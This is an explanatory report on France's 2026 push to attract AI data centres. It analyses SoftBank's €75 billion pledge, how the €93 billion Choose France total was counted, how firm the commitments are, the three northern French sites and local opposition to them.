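# France's AI investment pitch as 2026 G7 host: SoftBank's data centres and the Choose France pledges

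## Macron's AI pitch before the Evian summit

In the weeks before France hosted the G7 summit at Evian in the French Alps from 15 to 17 June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron promoted the country as the place for Europe to locate the large data centres that train and run AI models. His main argument was that France has 57 nuclear reactors and produces more electricity than it uses. He also cited two investment announcements. On 30 May SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor that owns about 11% of OpenAI, said it would spend up to €75 billion on French data centres. On 1 June companies pledged €93 billion at Choose France, the yearly summit where the French president hosts foreign business leaders and announces their investments.

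The government's €93 billion total for the Choose France summit already includes €45 billion of SoftBank's €75 billion pledge. SoftBank Group (2026) assigned that €45 billion to a first phase in the northern region of Hauts-de-France. The remaining €30 billion was for further sites that neither the company nor the government named. Counting SoftBank's money only once, the combined total is €123 billion. Press reports counted the pledges differently. Chang (2026) included SoftBank's full €75 billion and reached a total of over €110 billion for AI and data centres alone, more than the government gave for the whole summit.

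### What an AI data centre is

An AI data centre is a building or campus that holds many thousands of specialised chips wired together to work on the same calculations. The chips draw a lot of electricity and turn almost all of it into heat, so much of the rest of the site consists of transformers, backup power and cooling equipment.

Developers state the size of a data centre as the electrical power it is designed to draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). The power supply limits how much hardware the site can run, whatever chips it uses, and is slow to expand. Floor area is a poor guide to computing power, and a chip count goes out of date with each new generation. The summit's official press kit, Choose France's *9e édition du Sommet* (2026), lists projects ranging from an 18 MW campus near Lyon to SoftBank's 3.1 GW first phase.

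A site that drew 1 GW continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). At full load, SoftBank's first phase would therefore use about 27 TWh a year, about 30% of the 90 TWh that Macron said France exports.

Euros are a less reliable measure of size. SoftBank's plan costs about €15 billion per gigawatt. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, pledged more than €8 billion for 240 MW at Béthune, or over €33 billion per gigawatt. The two pledges almost certainly cover different things. Nebius sells computing as a service, and its figure probably includes the chips, which are the expensive part.

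### From the Paris summit to Versailles

France published its first AI strategy in 2018, but its drive for data centres took off at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Earlier summits in the series had dealt mainly with AI safety. Macron shifted the focus towards investment and announced €109 billion of commitments, a European answer to Stargate, the American data-centre programme that SoftBank helps to finance. Nearly half of the money, about €50 billion, came from a fund in the United Arab Emirates, according to The Star's *France gets US$108bil in investment pledges* (2026).

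SoftBank became involved a year later. Macron visited Japan from 31 March to 2 April 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Visit to Japan by H.E. Mr. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026), where he met Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive. Son later told reporters at the Élysée, the presidential palace, that Macron had asked him, "Masa, are you quick?", and that he had replied that he was (Rose and Bridge, Reuters, 2026). Macron said he had challenged Son to have the deal ready for 1 June, the date of Choose France.

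SoftBank's pledge, the largest of the summit, took two months to put together. That is enough time to choose among sites the French state had already prepared, but not long to find lenders and tenants for €45 billion of buildings. SoftBank published the plan on Saturday 30 May. On Monday morning, at the Élysée, it signed a partnership with Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, for a factory cluster in Dunkirk. The guests then moved on to Versailles.

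The Choose France summit has been held since January 2018. More than 200 foreign business leaders attended in 2026, and each edition includes nearly 400 one-to-one meetings between companies and the president, ministers or other French officials. Announced investment grew from €2.1 billion in 2018 to €40.8 billion in 2025. The 2026 total exceeded the €87 billion of the previous eight editions combined, and the government expected its 71 projects to create 15,600 jobs. The French Foreign Ministry's *Choose France 2026* (2026) describes AI as central to the programme.

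### What Macron promised

At Versailles, during the last Choose France summit of his presidency, Macron assured the executives in English that "everything you signed here will be executed and delivered on time". He also told them, "I put my credibility in front of you on the table" (AFP, 2026).

That morning, in the *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son* (2026), Macron had described SoftBank's first three gigawatts as "du sûr et du ferme" (certain and firm). He said work would start within months, the buildings would be complete between the end of 2029 and mid-2030, and the sites would be in full production by the end of 2030. SoftBank was more cautious, writing of "plans to deliver" 3.1 GW by 2031 on a web page with a legal notice that actual results may differ materially from forward-looking statements.

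Macron also spoke loosely about earlier Choose France summits, calling their €87 billion "confirmés, délivrés" (confirmed and delivered). The press kit his government handed out the same day gives that figure as the total for 231 announcements, and its table does not show how much companies have since spent.

Macron's claim that France had been Europe's most attractive country for foreign investors seven years running is better supported, but it rests on a yearly count of projects by the consultancy EY. Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews, in *President Emmanuel Macron announces €93 billion in 'Choose France' investments*, that France had 852 projects in 2025, 17% fewer than the year before. The United Kingdom came first by jobs created. The same article quotes the economist Sylvain Bersinger, who warned that business investment in France as a whole was depressed and reindustrialisation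 was still "more of a pious wish than a reality".

The electricity argument is the strongest part of the pitch, and Son backed it. He told reporters that France's position as a producer and exporter of energy was "absolutely crucial" for AI infrastructure, Daily Sabah reported. He also said that France already exports electricity, and that data centres would let it turn that electricity into "intelligence" and export that. In Britain, by contrast, OpenAI had paused a data-centre project in April, citing energy costs and regulation.

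### The case on the eve of the G7

Two articles on the summit's opening day set out the weaknesses of the pitch. In the fuller one, Bloomberg's *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers*, Nussbaum, Berthelot and Bergen (2026) treat the AI drive as a matter of Macron's legacy. He lost his majority in the lower house of parliament after calling snap elections in 2024. They judge that his wider effort to bring industry back has largely failed, and he never fully achieved his earlier ambition of a "startup nation". Data centres were an achievement he could still point to. His advisers called the effort "Project Marengo", after a battle of 1800 that Napoleon won by speed and that secured his hold on power.

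Investors might not follow through on their pledges. Fluidstack, a cloud-computing startup, pledged €10 billion for a French supercomputing site in 2025 and then dropped the project. SoftBank had made many AI commitments around the world, and it was unclear whether it could raise the money for all of them. The data centres would probably run on American chips and cloud services, which was awkward for Macron, who has long warned Europe against becoming a "vassal" of the United States. France's power surplus was also limited, and SoftBank's three northern sites would together need nearly twice the output of the country's most modern nuclear plant.

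Writing for The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026) drew on the Bloomberg piece in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* and argued more bluntly that the pitch rested on money and infrastructure Macron did not control. She called the pledges "multi-year and conditional" and identified nuclear power as the one advantage that did not depend on foreign capital. The criticism is fair but limited, since private companies pay for most data centres in most countries. The dependence matters more for France because Macron had staked his credibility on the result.

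Macron's term ends in May 2027, and French law bars him from a third, so he will have left office two and a half years before the first SoftBank buildings are complete on his own timetable. Bersinger, whom Bloomberg also interviewed, expected many of the likely successors to promise to discard Macron's legacy. The risk to data centres may be smaller, because the National Rally, the right-wing party that polls suggest will reach the presidential runoff, has supported simpler permits and faster data-centre construction. However, Bersinger also said that the party often changes its mind about technology. On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon has called for the "decolonization of technology" from American influence, which is harder to reconcile with the plan. By December the candidates were clashing over how France should achieve technological sovereignty, according to Euronews' *France's AI crossroads*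 (2026). Macron was still asking for more public and private investment in AI that same week, as Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported.

The G7 summit itself did little to advance France's investment pitch. Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined the leaders on the last day to discuss AI. The leaders adopted nine joint statements, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking. None was about AI or computing capacity, and the closest called for a safer digital space for minors. In his closing *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron mentioned data centres in only half a sentence, "we all want computing capabilities and data centres", before arguing for regulation. He spent longer on a planned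 forum in which democracies would set common standards for the most advanced models.

Access to those models had become urgent. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that the United States had just blocked foreign nationals from using the most advanced ones, and that Macron looked for a way at Evian to open them to "trusted partners". The ban exposed a gap in the pitch, because a country can host data centres and still need another government's permission to run the best models in them. Even so, Foxconn, Nvidia and the French company Mistral AI announced further infrastructure projects that week at VivaTech, a technology conference, according to Euronews' *From Foxconn to Nvidia* (2026).

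### From a pledge to a running building

A pledge is a company's public statement that it intends to invest. The company may already have a site, a permit, contracts and loans, or it may have none of these. To build a working data centre, a developer needs land, a grid connection, permits, money and customers. Developers usually pursue several of these at once, because each makes the others easier to get. Construction then takes several years.

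The French state has done most of its early work on land. A government task force has identified 63 sites with enough space, a possible grid connection and some local acceptance. At Bouchain, one of the three places in SoftBank's first phase, the landowner is the state-owned power company EDF. It chose SoftBank as "preferred bidder" for a 400 MW data centre under a construction lease, which would let SoftBank build on land it does not own. As preferred bidder, SoftBank has yet to sign the lease.

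The grid connection is often the slowest part. RTE, which operates the high-voltage network, has to confirm that the lines can carry the load and may have to build new ones. It offers a fast-track procedure for a few favourable sites above 400 MW, which cuts the wait to three or four years. It signed the first fast-track agreement in January 2026, for a campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. The Choose France press kit gives two figures for the grid capacity that data-centre projects had secured by the end of 2025, 6 GW on one page and 15 GW on the next, without explaining the difference.

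A large data centre also needs a building permit, often a change to the local land-use plan, and sometimes an exemption from endangered-species rules. A law of 26 May 2026 allows the government to name large data centres "projects of major national interest" (PINM in French). The state can then change the land-use plan itself and issue the building permit with the local authority's agreement, and the project can move up the queue for a grid connection. Even so, Chang reported that officials and investors were warning a week after the summit that power constraints and approvals could delay delivery.

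Data-centre developers tend to secure financing and customers at about the same time. A developer normally puts in part of the cost and borrows the rest, and lenders want to see who will pay for the computing over the life of the loan. Customers, in turn, want a date for when the site will have power. SoftBank Group said that its sites would serve AI companies, cloud providers, businesses, public institutions and researchers, but it named no customer or lender.

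Construction comes last and takes years. Contractors put up the shell, install the electrical and cooling equipment and bring in the chips, which the operator may order late to get the newest generation. Large campuses usually open in stages, so the operator can start selling computing before most of the announced capacity is built.

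## What the €93 billion contains

Six data-centre projects make up about €79.5 billion of the €93 billion, or 86%. The other 65 announcements, which range from a steelworks to a production line for Nutella biscuits, total about €13.4 billion. These figures come from adding up the entries in the *9th Summit Press Kit* (2026), the English version of the official list, published by Business France, the state agency that helps foreign companies invest. The press kit describes each project in a paragraph and gives a grand total, but doesn't show how that total was calculated.

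### The six data-centre projects

| Investor | Country | Amount counted (€ billion) | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | 45 | 3,100 |
| Brookfield | Canada | 10 | 700 |
| Nebius | Netherlands | 8 | 240 |
| MGX and Bpifrance | United Arab Emirates and France | 7.5 | not given |
| Verne and Ardian | United Kingdom and France | 5 | 500 |
| Phoenix Group | United Arab Emirates | 4 | about 500 |
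| Total | | 79.5 | about 5,040, without MGX and Bpifrance |

SoftBank's figure covers only its first phase. Brookfield, an asset manager, expects to raise its spending on French AI infrastructure to as much as €30 billion. It had already announced €20 billion in February 2025, so at most €10 billion is new. The 700 MW in the table is the initial grid capacity planned for Brookfield's new site at Escaudain, which Business France lists in a separate chapter on grid connections. The €30 billion also pays for an earlier campus near Cambrai, and nobody has published the split, so dividing it by 700 MW would not give the site's cost per megawatt.

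MGX, an Emirati investment fund, and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, are expanding Campus AI, their joint venture with Mistral AI and Nvidia. Their €7.5 billion pledge is for a second site, which they had not chosen by the time of the summit. They want to reach up to 3 GW in France, including the campus at Fouju.

Phoenix Group's €4 billion is the weakest figure in the table. The company and its partner DC Max described a first phase of 18 MW near Lyon, costing a little over €100 million, or less than 3% of that total. They might spend the full €4 billion if they went on to build about 500 MW across France.

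### The other 65 projects

| Group | Entries | € billion | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software, training and data-centre equipment | 8 | 3.1 | Salesforce, 2.0 |
| Energy | 8 | 2.8 | EDP, 1.3 |
| Logistics and transport | 6 | 2.8 | VGP, 1.5 |
| Steel, packaging and other heavy industry | 6 | 1.4 | Marcegaglia and Smurfit Westrock, 0.6 each |
| Health | 11 | 1.1 | Boehringer Ingelheim, 0.5 |
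| Space, defence, metals and machinery | 9 | 0.7 | USA Rare Earth, 0.2 |
| Finance | 4 | 0.6 | Freedom Holding, 0.5 |
| Consumer goods, events and recycling | 7 | 0.6 | E-Sport Foundation, 0.25 |
| Food and farming | 6 | 0.3 | Mars, 0.1 |

Adding the AI software, training and equipment group to the data centres brings AI's share to €82.6 billion, or 89%. Most of that group's money comes from Salesforce, the American customer-management software company. The rest includes €350 million over five years for an AI laboratory that the computer maker HPE runs in Grenoble with Nvidia, and at least €120 million from Foxconn and the French company Bull to make AI hardware in France. About a tenth of the €93 billion is for other sectors. Macron at one point described the whole sum as investment in data centres and AI, but then mentioned minerals, steel and health.

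Some of the demand behind the industrial pledges also comes from data centres. Liebherr, a Swiss engineering group, will spend about €90 million to nearly double output at its Colmar factory for very large engines, an expansion Business France attributes to the growth of data centres worldwide. The energy pledges depend less on AI. Among them, EDP of Portugal and Enertrag of Germany plan to spend a combined €2.4 billion on wind, solar, batteries and grid equipment by 2030.

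Of the 64 announcements with a stated amount, 33 are worth about €100 million or less. Together, those 33 add up to roughly €1.6 billion, under 2% of the total. The other seven of the 71 announcements, from Oracle, Baker Hughes, Chiesi, Luma Group, El Sewedy, GXO and Checkout.com, have no stated amount and so add nothing to the total.

The €93 billion includes more than capital spending. The Saudi-backed E-Sport Foundation's €250 million is the cost of staging the Esports World Cup in Paris in the summer of 2026, including hotels, transport and ceremonies. Databricks, an American data company, includes hiring, training and business development in its pledge, and the drinks group Diageo includes spending on people and brands. An accountant would book much of this as running costs.

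The entries also cover very different periods. The esports money was due to be spent within months of the summit, while the Swiss drugmaker Sandoz has until 2034 to spend its €150 million in Toulouse. The €93 billion therefore can't be converted into a meaningful annual rate of investment.

### Checking the addition

The data centres come to €79.5 billion and everything else to €13.4 billion, for a total of €92.9 billion. This rounds to the official €93 billion only if Phoenix Group's potential €4 billion is counted in full. If only Phoenix's Lyon campus is counted, the total falls to €89.0 billion.

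The government has not published its method, but counting Brookfield at €30 billion would bring the total to €112.9 billion, far above the official €93 billion. Officials therefore very likely counted only Brookfield's new money, but the full amount Phoenix Group aims to invest. This approach is cautious about the two largest pledges but generous to Phoenix's, which is much smaller.

A few other choices matter less:

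- The German software company SAP has a €300 million plan to 2032, of which it dated €100 million to the first three years. The sum above uses €100 million.
- BioEsol, a Mexican energy company, plans to finance up to €200 million of projects but would invest only €40 million directly. The sum uses €200 million.
- Adragos, a German drug manufacturer, gave a range of €40 million to €60 million. The sum uses the midpoint.
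- Where a company promised "more than" or "nearly" an amount, the sum uses the amount itself.

Salesforce's entry seems to contain a currency error. Its headline figure is an additional €2 billion, but the same paragraph describes a commitment growing from $3.5 billion to $5.5 billion. That increase is $2 billion, or about €1.7 billion at the exchange rate in Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*. Correcting the figure would lower the total to €92.6 billion, which still rounds to €93 billion.

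None of these choices changes the balance between data centres and other investments. Even counting only the first phase of Phoenix Group's project, data centres make up 85% of the money. SoftBank alone accounts for 48%.

### Why other totals circulated

The Financial Times' *France's €110bn AI boom tests Emmanuel Macron's tech ambitions* also gives a total of over €110 billion for AI alone, counting SoftBank's pledge in full. That total is compatible with the government's because adding SoftBank's later €30 billion to the six data-centre entries gives €109.5 billion, and the AI software and equipment group brings that to €112.6 billion.

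The same article put the new capacity at roughly 10 GW, equivalent to about ten nuclear reactors. One way to reach that figure is to add SoftBank's full 5 GW, Campus AI's full 3 GW, Brookfield's 700 MW at Escaudain, Nebius's 240 MW and 500 MW each from Verne and Phoenix Group, which gives 9.94 GW. That total includes 1.4 GW at Fouju that the Campus AI partners had announced a year earlier, as recorded in France Diplomatie's *8e édition du Sommet Dossier de presse* (2025), the press kit for the previous summit. Without Fouju, the new capacity would be about 8.5 GW.

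Chang assigned all €75 billion of SoftBank's money to three data centres in northern France, although only €45 billion is meant for them. Four days after the summit, Business France published a summary that listed SoftBank at "up to €75 billion" beneath the €93 billion total, without mentioning the €45 billion. A reader who subtracted €75 billion from the total would conclude that the remaining 70 projects were worth €18 billion, when they are worth about €48 billion.

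Reports of Amazon's pledge also differ. France 24's *Macron announces €93 billion in foreign investment at 'Choose France' summit* (2026), which drew on AFP, reported that the company would spend more than €15 billion on three new logistics sites, an extraordinary amount for two delivery stations and a distribution centre. Reuters gave €400 million, in line with the press kit, which puts four sites at over €400 million.

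Amazon did announce a €15 billion plan in early May, but it covers much more than warehouses. The plan is for all of France from 2026 to 2028 and includes operating expenses, Amazon's existing delivery network, and cloud and AI services. If the government had used the €15 billion figure at Choose France, its total would have been about €107.5 billion.

Even the €400 million includes a project that was already in Amazon's May plan, a distribution centre at Ensisheim, in Alsace, with 2,000 permanent jobs. The press kit lists more than 3,000 jobs across the four sites, but only about 1,000 of those are at the three sites announced at the summit.

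### Comparison with earlier summits

| Year | Announcements | € billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 2019 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 2020 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 2021 | 22 | 3.6 |
| 2022 | 35 | 10.8 |
| 2023 | 28 | 13.0 |
| 2024 | 56 | 15.0 |
| 2025 | 53 | 40.8 |
| 2026 | 71 | 93 |

Pledges from the first eight summits total €87.7 billion. The French original of the 2026 press kit, *9e édition du Sommet Dossier de presse* (2026), rounds this down to €87 billion, while the English version rounds it up to €88 billion.

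The jump in 2025 was smaller than it looks. France Diplomatie noted that three of that year's investments, worth €20.8 billion, carried out promises made three months earlier at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The amounts match Brookfield's €10 billion campus near Cambrai, the €8.5 billion first phase at Fouju and €2.3 billion from Digital Realty, an American data-centre operator. Without them, the 2025 summit produced €20 billion of new pledges, which is probably why France 24 gave that figure as the 2025 record. Adding the Choose France totals to the €109 billion from the Paris summit would therefore count some investments twice.

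The 2026 total avoids this problem for Brookfield by leaving out its earlier €20 billion. Whether it does so for Campus AI is less clear. In 2025 France Diplomatie placed the Fouju campus within an agreement between France and the United Arab Emirates for up to €50 billion of investment, the largest item in the Paris total. If the second campus falls under the same agreement, its €7.5 billion is part of that earlier pledge, now assigned to a specific project.

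Data centres account for all of the summit's growth since 2025. Pledges from other sectors, including drugs, food and manufacturing, have been roughly flat at best. In 2025 data centres made up at least €26 billion of the total, counting the €20.8 billion above and roughly €5.4 billion from Prologis, an American warehouse company that planned four data centres around Paris. That left at most €14.6 billion for everything else, compared with €13.4 billion in 2026, spread over more announcements. The 2024 summit reached €15 billion across all sectors.

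### How firm the promises are

Macron described the €93 billion as "investissements confirmés" (confirmed investments), but the press kit lists the projects under a chapter heading in which foreign companies "confirm their intention" to carry them out, and many entries contain conditions or ceilings. The table below sorts the money by the wording of each entry.

| Wording | € billion | Share | Largest entries |
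|---|---|---|---|
| States an investment ("announces", "will invest") | 63.4 | 68% | SoftBank, Nebius, Salesforce |
| Describes a plan ("plans", "is expected to") | 2.5 | 3% | Marcegaglia, InPost, Freedom Holding |
| Prices a site not yet chosen | 7.5 | 8% | MGX and Bpifrance |
| Sets a ceiling or a condition ("up to", "potential", "could") | 19.5 | 21% | Brookfield, Verne and Ardian, Phoenix Group |

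The sorting takes some judgement. The table puts Brookfield in the most cautious row because it "expects" to invest "up to" its total. SoftBank is in the firmest row because "up to" applies to its €75 billion but not to the initial €45 billion. SoftBank's placement matters more than all the others, since without it only 38% of the money is in plainly stated investments.

The French text is no firmer, so the translation did not introduce the caution. The *9e édition du Sommet Dossier de presse* describes Phoenix Group's €4 billion as "investissements potentiels" and Verne's pledge as an investment "pouvant atteindre" (that could reach) €5 billion.

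A few of the smaller pledges have unusually explicit conditions. Octopus, a British energy company, would spend up to €150 million on a heat-pump factory once enough French households install heat pumps. USA Rare Earth's expansion, which could exceed €175 million, depends on agreements with the US Department of Commerce that the company was still considering.

Some of the most definite promises are small. Ferrero, the Italian maker of Nutella, was putting €30 million into a biscuit line that would start that summer. Linde, an industrial gas company, said it would build and run a €55 million plant. The plant was due to open at the end of 2028, and Linde already knew which industries it would supply.

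In *Choose France 2026: €93 Billion Announced, €45 Billion Firm*, an article for the trade publication ActuIA, Nachez (2026) divided the pledges differently. He called SoftBank's €45 billion a firm contractual commitment and the full €93 billion a sum of maximum scenarios. He was right that the total mixes very different kinds of promises. But the press kit mentions no contract behind SoftBank's money, and a sum of maximum scenarios would have included SoftBank's full €75 billion.

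The wording of an entry is only a rough guide to what a company will build. Press officers write the entries, and a cautiously worded one may describe a better-prepared project. Brookfield's hedged €10 billion would go through Data4, an established data-centre operator it has owned since 2023. SoftBank's entry is more confident, but the company had not yet signed a lease at Bouchain.

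## SoftBank's three sites in northern France

The first phase of SoftBank's project would cost €45 billion and provide 3.1 GW of an eventual 5 GW at three sites between Paris and the Belgian border: Le Bosquel, Bouchain and Loon-Plage, next to Dunkirk. ActuIA's *SoftBank in France* cites an estimate by the market-research firm Synergy Research that France had about 1.6 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2024. The first phase alone would provide nearly twice that.

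SoftBank Group intends to work with SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer of power plants and data centres, and with other partners it did not name. The arrangements differ by site, and SoftBank has published the least about the largest one.

| Site | Capacity (MW) | Partner or landowner | Position announced by SoftBank or EDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loon-Plage | about 1,700, by subtraction | none named | listed as a site |
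| Le Bosquel | 1,000 | Sesterce | joint venture selected as developer |
| Bouchain | 400 | EDF | SoftBank is preferred bidder |

### Le Bosquel

Le Bosquel is a village near Amiens, close to the A16 motorway. Fluidstack, the start-up that abandoned its French plans, had committed to building a 1 GW data-centre campus in the local business park. It withdrew in March 2026 to concentrate on the United States, according to Baxtel's *Fluidstack*, an entry in an industry database. The local authority, a group of rural municipalities called Somme Sud-Ouest, then reopened its search for an operator. By 30 May SoftBank had taken Fluidstack's place with a project of the same size.

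SoftBank could announce a gigawatt so quickly partly because much of the preparation was already under way. Baxtel's *Bosquel Business Park (Hauts-de-France)* lists 33 hectares of immediately available land, capacity to expand to 1.4 GW and a fast-track grid connection, with the first 240 MW expected within two years. That is about a quarter of the power SoftBank wants, so the campus would probably open in stages. But Fluidstack's withdrawal shows that preparing a site does not guarantee a data centre will be built there.

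SoftBank Group (2026) announced that the developer would be a joint venture with Sesterce, a French company founded in 2018 that builds and runs clusters of AI chips. SoftBank owns the majority but did not disclose the exact split or how much each partner would invest. It promotes the location as close enough to Paris, Brussels, Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt to serve customers there with little network delay.

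The campus would have 400 permanent jobs in operations, energy systems, security and maintenance. The joint venture also plans a community centre and a €10 million endowment fund, which it would manage with the regional government. The fund is meant to promote the use of AI in local businesses, schools, universities and community organisations, not to compensate neighbours for noise or lost farmland. At the first phase's average cost of about €14.5 billion per gigawatt, the fund would equal less than 0.1% of the cost of the campus.

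SoftBank promises technology that minimises water use, but has not said how much water it will use. In October 2025, seven months before SoftBank's announcement, DREAL Hauts-de-France, the state's regional environment office, received an application from Somme Sud-Ouest to drill a well at Le Bosquel for a refrigeration process. The well is probably for a data centre, although it could also be for a cold store.

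### Bouchain

The Bouchain site, between Cambrai and Valenciennes, is a former EDF thermal power plant. Old power stations suit data centres because high-voltage lines already run to them. EDF invited companies to express an interest in the site and named SoftBank "Preferred Bidder No. 1", which suggests it may have kept at least one other bidder in reserve. EDF said it chose SoftBank for the project's technical, legal and financial robustness and its fit with the site and the local environment.

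SoftBank must still carry out technical, environmental and administrative studies, a stage EDF calls due diligence. During that stage the two companies are to sign a preliminary lease. They will sign the final lease only once SoftBank has the necessary permits. Under French law a construction lease runs for 18 to 99 years, and the buildings normally pass to the landowner when it ends.

EDF gave no dates for these steps, and it is unclear how far the studies had progressed by December. If SoftBank waits for the final lease before building, Macron's timetable leaves three to three and a half years from December 2026 for both permits and construction.

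### Loon-Plage and the port's tender

Loon-Plage is a port town just west of Dunkirk, near the six reactors of the Gravelines nuclear plant. SoftBank has not published the size of its data centre there. Subtracting Le Bosquel and Bouchain from the 3.1 GW total leaves 1.7 GW, or 55% of the first phase. At the average cost per gigawatt, that would be roughly €25 billion of investment. Neither SoftBank's announcement nor the press kit confirms the figure or names a landowner or development partner for the site.

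The port of Dunkirk is also running a competitive tender for a data centre in its Western Harbour. In SoftBank's announcement, the head of the port, Maurice Georges, and the mayor of Dunkirk, Patrice Vergriete, welcomed "this major industrial project" and said it "comes alongside" the tender. The two schemes therefore appear to be separate. SoftBank would have its site at Loon-Plage, and the port would choose a developer for another data centre nearby.

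The wording leaves some doubt, however. Part of the Western Harbour is in Loon-Plage, and the "industrial project" the two men welcomed could be the factory cluster SoftBank is planning at the port with Schneider Electric. If so, the tender might cover the site SoftBank has announced, and SoftBank would still have to win it. Macron's assurance that all three sites were confirmed supports the first reading, but it would be easier to trust if SoftBank or the port had published the site's location and size.

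### The factory cluster and the jobs

SoftBank and Schneider Electric plan two factories at the port of Dunkirk. SoftBank would run one, making enclosures, and Schneider would assemble power modules for data centres in the other. Making this equipment in a factory leaves less work to do on site, which could help SoftBank finish three large campuses at about the same time. The factories would have to open well before the data centres to help much, but SoftBank gave no opening date or cost for them.

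Macron presented the partnership as a step towards making France a leader in the production of AI robots. Under its narrower published plan, SoftBank would use its robotics and automation to manufacture data-centre equipment. Macron said his team and SoftBank had also identified projects to build robots in France, but he declined to describe them.

Choose France gives the following job figures for the first phase:

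- about 8,600 jobs in construction
- 900 direct jobs running the data centres
- 350 jobs in the factory cluster

SoftBank wrote of "thousands of high-skilled jobs", but the permanent jobs in this list total only 1,250. Of the 900 operating jobs, 400 would be at Le Bosquel and 500 at Bouchain and Loon-Plage together, although those two sites would have twice Le Bosquel's capacity.

Each operating job would correspond to €50 million of investment. Data centres employ few people for their cost, but SoftBank's sites would have few jobs even by that standard, at about 290 per gigawatt, compared with 500 for Nebius's site at Béthune and 660 for the campus that Verne and Ardian plan near Paris. Larger sites may need fewer staff per gigawatt. The companies may also count jobs differently, since some cloud providers employ engineers who look after customers as well as buildings.

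If the government's total of 15,600 jobs for the whole summit includes all three SoftBank items, those items make up 63% of it. Most of their jobs are in construction and would end when the buildings are finished.

### How firm the three gigawatts are

Macron called the three gigawatts certain and said of his government's approach, "on annonce quand c'est sûr" (we announce things when they are certain). The documents SoftBank and EDF published describe less settled plans. At Bouchain, SoftBank had a preferred position in a bidding process. At Le Bosquel, a local authority had selected its joint venture, but SoftBank mentioned no permit or purchase of land. For Loon-Plage, the documents gave only the place name.

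A more charitable reading of Macron's speech is that France had guaranteed its own side of the deal, the land and power. He told Son that "we" had guaranteed three gigawatts, and he credited local authorities and the grid operator RTE with preparing the sites to connect quickly. The French state can't guarantee that SoftBank will raise and spend €45 billion.

The dates also differ. SoftBank's "by 2031" could match Macron's target of finished buildings by mid-2030, or it could allow the company another year. The later date is more plausible for the phase as a whole, because the full 3.1 GW won't be ready until the last of the three sites is finished.

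### What happened between June and December

Six months after Macron promised an early start to construction, there was little public sign of it. In mid-July, Pires (2026) reported in a Portuguese newspaper article, *SoftBank avança com investimento de 75 mil milhões de euros em IA*, that SoftBank was going ahead with the investment. He repeated the capacity, sites and factory plans from the company's May announcement and reported no new contract or permit.

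The only reported official step came on 10 November. 东方财富网's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026), a one-sentence item on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, reported that SoftBank had obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW data-centre project in France. The item, credited to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, did not name the site or the procedure.

"Fast-track status" could refer to RTE's accelerated grid connection or to designation as a project of major national interest (PINM). PINM designation seems more likely, because it is a status, while RTE's procedure leads to a connection agreement. Baxtel also lists Le Bosquel as already having a fast-track connection, so a new grid decision there would be less newsworthy. Either would help SoftBank, but neither is a building permit.

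The project's 1.3 GW does not match any of the three sites as SoftBank described them. Bouchain is far too small. Le Bosquel could hold 1.3 GW if SoftBank enlarged its campus, since the site has room for 1.4 GW according to Baxtel. Loon-Plage is also possible if its planned size is below the 1.7 GW that subtraction suggests, or if the status covers only part of the site. The project could also be a fourth site that SoftBank had not named in May.

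Construction at Le Bosquel does not seem to have started. In *« Pour eux, la vie des gens ne compte pas »*, published on 4 December by the campaigning newspaper *Fakir*, Pocréaux (2026) still described the data centre as one that was supposed to come to the village.

### The other 1.9 GW

SoftBank has not named the sites for the remaining 1.9 GW. At the Élysée on 1 June, Macron said that other sites had already been found, and that he and Son had discussed more data centres that morning.

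The remaining €30 billion is less certain than the first €45 billion. ActuIA, citing Son's interview with the newspaper *La Tribune Dimanche*, reported that SoftBank would release it only once all 3.1 GW of the first phase was in place. Taken literally, this means the second phase could not begin before 2030 on Macron's timetable, and perhaps not until 2031 on SoftBank's. TechRepublic's *SoftBank Plans €75B AI Data Center Buildout in France* noted that the company had published no schedule beyond the first phase.

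SoftBank could still secure land and power earlier. Grid connections take years, so a company planning to build in 2031 would have good reason to apply well before then. If the 1.3 GW project reported in November is a new site, it would account for about two-thirds of the missing capacity.

### Opposition to the sites

The best-documented local opposition is at Le Bosquel. Residents there fear that the data centre will raise temperatures for kilometres around, take farmland and water, pollute the area and make noise, Pocréaux reported. They also complain that the project is overriding regulations and local people. In *« L'IA s'installe chez les “bouseux” »* (roughly, "AI moves in with the yokels"), published by the independent news site *Basta!*, Louis describes villagers in Picardy who oppose a 1 GW project on farmland. The location and size suggest that this is the Le Bosquel project. The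 villagers' slogan, "Pas de data center, ni ici ni ailleurs !" (no data centre, here or anywhere else), suggests that moving the project to another village would not satisfy them.

Sources disagree on how much land the project would take. Louis gives 640,000 square metres (64 hectares), and Pocréaux compares the concrete base to a hundred football pitches, or about 70 hectares. Baxtel lists 33 hectares as immediately available. The figures are compatible if the campus would expand beyond the first plots to cover about twice that area.

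The fear about heat is harder to judge. A 1 GW campus at full load would give off about 1 GW of heat. Spread over the area within one kilometre, that is about 320 watts per square metre, more than twice the average sunlight in northern France. Spread over the area within five kilometres, it is about 13 watts per square metre, a tenth of the sunlight. Noticeable warming close to the site is therefore plausible, depending on the wind and the cooling system, but a rise of several degrees across many kilometres is much less plausible.

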